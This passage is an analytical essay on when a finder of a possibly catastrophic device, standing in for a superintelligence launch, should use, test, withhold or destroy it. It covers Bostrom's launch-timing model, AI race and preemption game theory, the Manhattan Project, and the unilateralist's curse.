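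His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, they face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that everyone dies. This holds for any x below about 97%. The break-even formula gives the same answer, since the gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40. In the finder's example, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the benefit is good. In Bostrom's model, the benefit is 34 times as large as the loss.

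The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

### How long Bostrom would wait

The 97% threshold applies only to a choice between now and never. Bostrom also considers launching later, after more work on safety has reduced the risk. In his basic model, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

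t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
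| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk low enough to launch | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

If safety improves slowly, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, so it is best to launch even when the risk is high. If it improves quickly, a short wait is enough to make the launch much safer. The best launch date is latest when the initial risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly.

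Other assumptions change the delays in various ways:

- Caring less about the distant future makes it better to wait, because the extra centuries of life count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatience favours launching sooner.
- Valuing each extra year less than the last makes people more cautious. Bostrom uses a fairly mild version of this. If both lifespans were fixed, it would lower the 97% threshold only to about 93%.
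- Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.
- A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would make a longer delay worthwhile, because fewer people would die waiting.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he would drop the fixed pause and launch sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing.

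The finder already has the device, so following this advice means studying it before using it. Bostrom's point about diminishing returns also gives the finder a reason to stop studying it eventually.

He warns that a pause might come too early to be useful, or turn into a permanent ban without anyone deciding that it should. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. One more day's delay may seem worthwhile every day, so the launch never happens. He therefore doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves.

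### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is appalled that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's calculations, even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work is almost useless, reducing the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. If the risk fell by 10% a year, waiting until it reached 19% would be optimal in the same model. That is much less extreme, though it would still horrify most people.

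Häggström also objects that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people without asking what they want. He guesses, without survey data, that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's model allows for some reluctance to gamble, but probably not for the reluctance Häggström has in mind.

The surgery comparison is also weak because a patient normally decides for themselves, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including healthy young people who, by Bostrom's account, would generally benefit from waiting longer. Häggström thinks the launch should require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. But delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those who will die before the launch,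 so requiring consent only for the launch needs further justification.

The most important objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. Suppose that without superintelligence, civilization would last another 100,000 years at its present size. A catastrophe would then destroy about 100,000 years of human life for each person alive today. If superintelligence would still add only 1,360 years per living person, the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never falls from 97% to about 1.3%. If it would also greatly improve the lives of future people, the threshold would rise again.

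Bostrom acknowledges this limitation and leaves the other perspective for later work. He notes that his earlier research found that very long delays can be best when future generations count. Häggström replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first.

How long the finder should be willing to wait depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Suppose the probability of catastrophe, p, is 5%, the finder could learn the truth by waiting, and each year of delay loses 2.5% of the remaining benefit because people die before they can enjoy it. If the benefit is worth 100 and a catastrophe −1,000, waiting is better than using the device now as long as the answer will arrive within about 30 years. If a catastrophe takes away only the 40 years that each living person has left, compared with a gain of 1,360 years, it is worth about −3 on the same scale, and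 the finder should wait no more than about three weeks.

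## Whether the risk that another acts first justifies using the device

Waiting keeps the finder's options open only while nobody else uses the device. If a rival might use it first, the finder has a reason to act early that is unrelated to the device's safety. Acting for this reason is called preemption.

The economist Robin Hanson gave a short version of the argument in 2008, using the ring of power from *The Lord of the Rings*. In his example, the ring sits on a pedestal with a dozen people around it, and whoever takes it first becomes all-powerful. Hanson said he would take the ring if he believed that the group couldn't make a deal, that somebody else was about to grab it, and that he would use its power better than that person. He accepted that others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

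For the finder of a dangerous device, the argument needs four premises:

1. Somebody else will probably use the device if the finder doesn't.
2. Their use of it would turn out worse than the finder's.
3. The finder can neither make a deal with them nor destroy the device.
4. Acting early doesn't make the race itself more dangerous.

### How likely the rival has to be

At p = 10%, using the device has an expected value of −10, so a finder without rivals would withhold it. Suppose a rival will use the device with probability r if the finder withholds it. The rival runs the same 10% risk, and the finder gets nothing if the rival succeeds. Withholding then has an expected value of −1,000 × 0.1 × r = −100r, which is worse than −10 when r is above 10%.

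The finder may also benefit from a rival's success. If that benefit is 80, withholding is worth r × (0.9 × 80 − 100) = −28r, and the threshold rises to about 36%.

Instead of withholding the device, the finder could first run the test that was worth 62 without a rival. If the rival can act only during the test, and the rival's success is worth nothing to the finder, testing is worth 62 × (1 − r) − 100r.

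| Alternative to using the device at once | Value | Using is better if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold, rival's success worth 0 | −100r | 10% |
| Withhold, rival's success worth 80 | −28r | 36% |
| Test first, rival's success worth 0 | 62 − 162r | 44% |
| Test first, rival's success worth 80 | 62 − 90r | 80% |
| Destroy the device at a cost of 5 | −5 | Never |

A finder who compares only using the device with withholding it may therefore act much too soon. At r = 30%, using it is worth −10 and withholding it −30, but testing it first is worth about +13.

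Destroying the device is better than using it at any value of r, as long as the loss from destroying it is less than 10. But destroying it stops the rival only if the rival would have used the same device. If the rival has its own, the finder takes the loss and still faces the danger from the rival's device.

The 10% threshold for using the device rather than withholding it is low because a device with p = 10% is only slightly too dangerous to use. The threshold rises to 60% if p is 20% and to 90% if p is 50%.

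### When the rival is certain to act

If r is 100%, the finder faces the same chance of catastrophe whatever it does. Using the device is then better than withholding it by

(1 − p)(100 − b)

where b is the finder's benefit from the rival's success. The size of the catastrophe has cancelled out. Even at p = 99%, with b = 0, using the device is worth −989 and withholding it −990, so the finder should use it.

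Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, bases a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on this cancellation. The first of two players to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a successful AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and S is the follower's share of the value. D is the harm each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is what the leader invests.

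The payoffs from leading and following contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better than following whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)π]. But the leader's payoff is positive only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because players there deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

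With the finder's figures, no sharing and an investment of 9, the region in which competitors race against their own interests runs from a prize of 10 to about 121, so it includes a prize of 100. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the region would run from 10 to about 1,121. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone from racing.

Tan suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A regulator could require developers to deposit money that they lose if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make a developer as careful as a planner who counts the harm to both players. Tan admits that nobody could afford this for a global catastrophe, but thinks smaller deposits would help. The players could also agree to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 48% of it.

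Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the players' estimates of D. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved a planned release. These decisions seem to be evidence against the prediction, although Tan's model allows a developer to slow down while it is confident that no rival is close.

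### How much depends on certainty

The cancellation depends on comparing leading with following, which assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a side that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the finder's terms, r is 0% in the standoff and 100% in the AGI race.

For values in between, using the device is better than withholding it by

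(1 − p)(100 − rb) − (1 − r)pD

where D is again the size of the catastrophe. The second term disappears only if r is exactly 100%. At p = 10% and b = 0, the thresholds are:

| Value of the catastrophe | Using is better than withholding if r is above |
|---|---|
| −1,000 | 10% |
| −4,900 | 82% |
| −100,000 | 99.1% |

The risk of catastrophe can deter even a finder who is almost sure the rival will act. If the finder counts future generations and values the catastrophe at −100,000, a 1% chance that the rival will hold back is enough reason to withhold the device.

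Tan's model also omits much of the value of waiting. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research, but compares the leader and the follower at the same moment, with the same π. The comparison therefore leaves out how much another month of research would raise π.

### Whether both sides can hold back

The rival is also making a decision, and may be worried about the finder. Suppose each has a copy of the device, and if both use it, each has an even chance of being first and getting the whole benefit. The finder's expected values are:

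| | Rival withholds (p = 5%) | Rival uses (p = 5%) | Rival withholds (p = 10%) | Rival uses (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder uses | +45 | −2.5 | −10 | −55 |
| Finder withholds | 0 | −50 | 0 | −100 |

At p = 5%, the finder and the rival are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by using the device whatever the other does, so both use it and get −2.5 each, although they would have got 0 each if both had held back.

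At p = 10%, the finder's best choice depends on how likely the rival is to use the device. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. Holding back is stable because neither side gains by being the only one to use the device. The finder should use it only if it thinks the rival is more than about 18% likely to do so. This is higher than the earlier threshold of 10% because a finder who joins a race may still come second.

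*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many people misclassify the race to build superintelligence as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of doom is high enough that building alone is no longer worthwhile. With the finder's figures, this threshold is the break-even probability, 9.1%. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. It doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a player who builds alone can't lose to anyone.

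Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, get a similar result for two countries that can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

where x is the chance that a country developing at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 10%. The left side is then 40. If accelerating adds a 10% risk of losing 1,000, c is 100, and both countries can stably keep to the normal pace. If it adds only a 3% risk, c is 30 and both will accelerate.

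Even when restraint is stable, Abraham and colleagues find that a country will accelerate if it expects its rival to. They therefore emphasise ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. In their version with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round, countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, but only if they can detect cheating.

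Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues model the situation before a race begins, while he models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The two models therefore differ more in r than in their mathematics. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see room for cooperation. They call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" and argue that the assumptions that make winning seem essential also make the race extremely dangerous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

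### Fear of the other side's fear

Two finders can use their devices even if both would rather leave them alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

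To see how this fear could grow, suppose a finder and its rival each know only that the other's estimate of p is equally likely to be anywhere from 8% to 18%, and each assumes it will be first if it acts. Without any fear of the other, each side would use the device only if its own estimate were below 9.1%, so each has an 11% chance of acting. But a side that expects an 11% chance of preemption will use the device if its estimate is below about 10.1%. That raises the chance of acting to 21%, which raises the threshold to 11.2%. After a few more steps, both sides use the device even if they put the danger at 18%.

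This doesn't always happen. If the estimates range from 8% to 28%, the process stops when each side has a 10% chance of acting. Only a shock, such as a false report that made a rival's attack seem more than 60% likely, would restart it. Even with the narrower range, the process would stop at about 23% if each side allowed for an even chance of coming second when both act.

Schelling's analysis suggests that a finder can make itself safer by becoming less threatening to its rival. If it stores the device where activating it would take months and the rival could watch, the rival has less reason to act out of fear. Secret preparations give the rival more reason to do so if it hears rumours of them.

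### What a race does to study

Preemption can also cut short an investigation that both sides would like to finish. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole in which two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The falling cost gives both firms a reason to wait, but each wants to adopt just before the other. They keep moving their planned dates earlier until adopting first is no better than adopting second.

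In that model, the firm that goes first pays the cost of going early. For the finder, the main drawback of using the device early is a greater risk of catastrophe, which it would also suffer if the rival went first. This drawback therefore doesn't stop each side from trying to act before the other, and both can keep moving their plans earlier until neither studies the device at all. Steg also finds equilibria without preemption that may leave both firms better off, so a rush isn't always the only stable outcome.

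Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, explains why firms sometimes wait even though it pays to be first. Moving early achieves little if a rival would respond quickly and wipe out the advantage. Weeds compares this to a long-distance race, where runners stay in a pack for most of the distance because breaking away would only make the others speed up.

This could apply to preparations for using the device. If activating it takes a year of construction that the rival can see and match, neither side gains much by starting early. But it doesn't apply to the final step if using the device gives a permanent advantage before the rival can respond. Tan assumes that AGI would give the leader this kind of advantage. If a follower could catch up within months, there would be much less reason to hurry.

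*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) studies the conflict between learning and acting first more directly. Two players can take a safe action, take an irreversible risky one, or pay to learn more. The risky action is better only if conditions are favourable, and whoever takes it first gets a premium. Neither can see what the other is doing or has learned.

A single player in this model would always investigate if doing so were free. With a rival, players who are optimistic enough may take the risky action immediately even then. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because the time spent learning gives the rival a chance to take the premium. A larger premium narrows the range of beliefs for which the players investigate.

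Bai also finds that a player can't plan to stop investigating on a fixed date, because the rival would want to act just before that date. In the equilibria where both investigate, players who have found nothing conclusive after a certain time start to act at random moments. A finder who announces that it will finish its tests in June may similarly give its rival a reason to act in May.

In one respect, the finder is worse off than Bai's players, who can avoid the loss by taking the safe action. The finder would suffer from the rival's mistake as well as its own, which also gives it a reason to share bad news. If the test flags the device and p rises to 33%, a rival that trusts the result would use the device only if it thought the finder was more than 80% likely to use it first.

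### What a race does to safety

In the discussion so far, the risk of using the device has been the same with or without a race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might increase that risk. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

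A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
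| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and having more teams usually does too. Knowing about each other's capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. Tan sees a similar problem with monitoring, which lets a developer take its time if it proves that a rival is years away but may make the developer rush if the rival is nearly ready.

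These risks are high partly because the enmity is high. On the finder's scale, the gap between a success and a catastrophe is 1,100. If the rival's success is worth 0 to the finder, the finder loses only 100 by coming second, so its enmity is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. Two teams with this level of enmity would take full precautions if neither knew anything about capabilities. If they knew everything, the risk of disaster would be about 9%. Rivals are therefore most likely to keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other when each regards the other's victory as nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

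Even a smaller increase in risk can change the finder's decision. If racing raises p from 10% to 18% for both sides, using the device is worth −98 and withholding it is worth −180r. Using it is then the better choice only if r, the probability that the rival acts, is above 54%.

### Believing that one's own use would be safer

Hanson would take the ring only if he thought he'd use it better than the next person. For the finder, that might mean operating the device more carefully than a rival would. Suppose the finder thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it uses the device and 20% if the rival does, and that the finder gains nothing from the rival's success. Withholding is then worth −200r, where r is the chance that the rival uses the device if the finder doesn't, and using the device is better when r is above 5%.

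The size of the catastrophe, D, now matters again, but as a reason to act. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. If each side thinks it is the careful one, those who fear the catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race. Tan gives the example of Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to rivals whose AI he distrusted.

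Finders can easily be wrong about this, especially since those who think their own use would be safest are also likely to have underestimated the danger. If the finder's own risk is really 20% too, using the device is worth −120, and the true threshold is 60% instead of 5%. At r = 30%, the finder would use the device because it valued using it at −10 and not using it at −60, but using it would really be worth −120.

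In Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, several wise characters refuse the ring because they expect it to corrupt them. A finder may have good intentions now, but if the device lets the finder act without anyone's cooperation, it will also remove some of the pressures that made the finder behave well.

### The German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of people building a terrible weapon because they feared someone worse would build it first. At the start, the fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's leading physicists. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

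By 1942, the German army had concluded that it couldn't build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, and the German project remained small. The US Army took charge of the American project that year. The Allies didn't know how far behind the Germans were. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to making one.

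The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he thought an Allied bomb was the only way to deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb program, he left Los Alamos. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Officials asked him not to discuss his reasons, so his departure could hardly influence anyone else. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the remaining scientists tested the bomb in July.

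By then, the project could continue without the German threat, for reasons Rotblat described in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. Many of his colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

This case shows that an estimate of r can be badly wrong for years, and that people may not reconsider when the estimate falls. A finder who planned to use a device at p = 10% only because of a rival should withhold it if r falls below 10%. One case can't show how often fears of a rival are mistaken, though, and the Allies would have been reckless to assume in 1939 that Germany would fail.

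The Allied project to build a bomb before Germany also helped the Soviet Union build one. Spies passed details of the American design to the Soviets, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Even if the premises are true, some philosophers doubt that they justify doing something terrible. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning makes people as responsible for what others do as for what they do themselves, and treats George's deepest commitments as just one more thing to weigh.

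The obvious reply is that George would be protecting his conscience at the expense of the weapons' victims. This reply is strong when the rival is certain to act and would be much more dangerous than the finder. If the finder's use carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's would carry a 50% risk, refusing makes a catastrophe five times as likely, and the finder would find that hard to defend to the people who might die.

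But the rival is rarely certain to act. At p = 10% and r = 20%, the calculation favours using the device over withholding it, although there is an 80% chance that nobody else would have used it. A finder who acts on this basis can honestly say only that someone else might have used the device, and after a catastrophe nobody could check whether anyone would have.

Derek Parfit described another difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference, yet together they have killed someone. Parfit concluded that people should also ask whether they belong to a group that together does harm. Two finders who each use the device because the other will are in the same position. Each would do worse by holding back alone, but because both use it, each ends up at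 −55 instead of 0.

Parfit's point gives the finder a reason to seek an agreement, but if the rival refuses, what the finder should do depends on why it wants to be first. If it only wants to prevent a more dangerous person from using the device, it can defend its decision to everyone else. If both would run the same risk, the advantage of going first is (1 − p)(100 − b), which comes entirely from who gets the benefit. A finder who cares equally about everyone, and expects the rival to share the benefits just as widely, should set b at 100. Withholding the device at p = 10% is then worth −10r, which is never worse than the −10 from using it.

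## When several finders can each act alone

Finders who want the same things for everyone gain nothing by beating each other to the device. But having several finders still raises the chance that one of them will use it when they shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while developing a vaccine. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

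Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several well-meaning agents can each take an action alone and each judges its value with some error. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic estimate. Suppose five finders each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that using the device is good. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one uses the device is about 41%. With twenty finders, it is about 88%.

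### The model

In the formal model, each agent's estimate is the action's true value, V, plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V is negative, so nobody should act. The chance that a given agent acts anyway is

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. (Here p is the chance of a misjudgment, not the risk from the device.) The chance that at least one of N agents acts is

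P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance of acting. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, and the errors average out to zero. As the group grows, the highest estimate gets further above the truth, even though the average estimate gets closer to it.

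Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. When bidders each estimate an item's value, the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate.

Having more finders can sometimes help, because one may act when the others are too cautious. Suppose five finders have identical copies of a device that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Each runs the earlier test, which flags 90% of dangerous devices and 20% of benign ones, and the tests' errors are independent. The first use by anyone brings the whole benefit or causes the catastrophe.

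| Who decides | Chance of use if dangerous | Chance of use if benign | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finder alone | 10% | 80% | 62 |
| Any of the five can use it | 41% | almost 100% | 49 |
| Any of the five can block it | 0.001% | 33% | 29 |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 94% | 84 |

Two finders acting separately would get an expected value of 67, slightly more than one finder gets, because the second can use a benign device that the first wrongly rejected. Each additional finder after that lowers the expected value. With 22 finders, it is below zero, and everyone would be better off if nobody had a device.

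### When anyone can block a good action

The third row of the table shows the curse in reverse. If everybody has to agree, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and a good action is too likely to be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues retell a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he stays. A real example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

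In the table, giving every finder a veto does worse than letting any finder use the device, because it leaves two thirds of the benign devices unused. The veto does better if the value of the catastrophe is below about −1,480.

When several finders share a single device, any one of them could use it or destroy it. The result then depends on whether the most hopeful finder or the most fearful one acts first.

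### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people acting for the common good. Anyone who can take or block an action alone should become less likely to do so, by enough that the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. They suggest three ways to follow it.

The simplest solution is for the finders to talk. If the five pooled their test results, they would use the device when at least three tests had passed, which is the majority rule in the table. But finders may not know that the others exist, and people often still disagree after sharing everything they know. Looking for other finders also means telling people about the device, which could create more finders.

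If the finders can't talk to each other, each can still adjust its own estimate of the risk. A finder whose test gave a pass puts the risk at 1.4%. But its decision matters only if none of the other four uses the device. If each of them would use it after a pass, and none does, then all four must have got a flag, and the risk is about 85%. So the finder should not use the device.

Now suppose all five reason this way. Nobody uses the device whatever the tests show, so the others' restraint is no longer evidence of danger. The estimated risk after a pass returns to 1.4%, which is low enough to favour using the device again. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* shows that perfectly rational agents can escape this loop by choosing at random whether to act. With the figures above, each finder should use the device with a probability of about 53% if it passes their test.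 The others' restraint then raises a finder's estimate of the risk from 1.4% to 1 in 11, the break-even probability. The expected value for the group rises from 49 to about 60.

*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) proves that when identical agents follow the best strategy they can share without communicating, none of them can improve the result by departing from it alone. But when the strategy is random, a single agent can also change its probability without making the result worse. A finder therefore has no strong reason to keep to 53%, and if all five raised it to 100%, they would be back at 49.

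This method also leaves a high rate of error. In the post's example, fifteen agents have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and each should act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, they still take a harmful action about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all followed their impressions and about 2% if they decided by majority vote.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do such calculations. The post gives more reason for hope, citing a study that found firms behaved rationally in federal auctions. But those firms could learn from earlier auctions, while a finder may face this decision only once.

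The third approach is for the finder to keep its own opinion but let a group procedure decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest finder may decide, the expected value is 62, the same as for one finder alone. More realistic options are to follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act on the imagined result of such a vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

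### What conformity asks of a confident finder

A finder whose test has passed expects a value of about +85 from using the device. If the other four have voted against using it, the principle still requires the finder not to use it. The finder only has to accept that a group whose members all act on their own conclusions will make too many mistakes, not that the other four are right.

The principle can also require a finder to allow a use it thinks is wrong. If four finders vote to use the device and the fifth could stop them, the fifth should normally let them go ahead. This is much harder to accept when the fifth expects a catastrophe. The majority in the example would rarely use a dangerous device, but that depends on their tests being good.

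It isn't obvious who should get a vote either. Counting only people who could use the device excludes those who never acquired one because they thought it was a bad idea, which biases the vote towards use. It also excludes everyone else the catastrophe would kill. But a finder who intends to use the device however the vote goes has a weak claim to take part. When the question is whether to reveal a secret, outsiders can't vote on it properly without learning the secret. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) suggests that those who know the secret could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it too.

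### Whether the curse matters in practice

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. Society even benefits from entrepreneurs who overestimate their chances, since a few turn out to be right.

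Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention in three areas where these protections are weak: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. A device of unknown origin falls into all three. The finder can therefore take little reassurance from his reply unless they hand the device to an institution that can stop its use.

Another objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among those people, though he might not have if the vote had included the public.

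*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online post, goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle that adds to it would mostly slow progress. Its examples of people who acted alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged that a warning of American missiles was false.

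These examples are weaker evidence about the device than they seem. The model is about people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it, so it doesn't apply to Tubman and the slaveholders. One commenter made the same point about Ellsberg. Semmelweis is a better example because other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But if he had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands. Petrov helped to prevent an irreversible act, whereas a finder who uses the device alone may commit one.

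Acting alone has also caused harm. In 1859, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. People may remember the successes better than the failures.

Bostrom and colleagues give two further replies. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance, in which case removing it would have made things worse. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. Many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge may have amounted to one large bet on science, and a single bet can pay off even if it was unwise. Neither reply shows that the principle would have helped in the past, but we can learn little about a device that could end civilization from a good record in which most mistakes were recoverable.

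The 41% figure also depends on the errors being independent. If all five finders rely on the same laboratory, they will be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody wrongly uses the device falls to 10%. But a majority vote would then not reduce the risk any further, because its chance of error is also 10%.

### How like-minded finders can frighten each other into acting

Even finders who would share the benefits equally will fear that another will act first if each trusts only itself. Suppose each again puts the risk at 10% for its own use and 20% for anyone else's. Using the device is worth −10 to a finder, and letting someone else use it is worth −120. The finder should act first if it thinks the chance that another will use the device is more than about 8%.

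If there are five finders and each of the other four has just over a 2% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of those four acts passes 8%. If a finder expects each of the others to misjudge the device 10% of the time, the chance that at least one does is 34%. So a finder who understands the unilateralist's curse may treat the curse as a reason to use the device immediately. If all five think this way, somebody will certainly use it. If the true risk is 20% for everyone, they get −120 instead of 0, although each would have held back if they had trusted the others to do the same.

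Tan says that developers who trust only themselves are victims of the unilateralist's curse. This is a looser use of the term. In the original model, the action has the same value no matter who takes it, and the agents misjudge that value rather than each other.

The two problems can occur together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, Rotblat realised in 1939, before he joined the Manhattan Project, that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. They think it plausible that other scientists did the same. They also write that after war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and that this started the British project.

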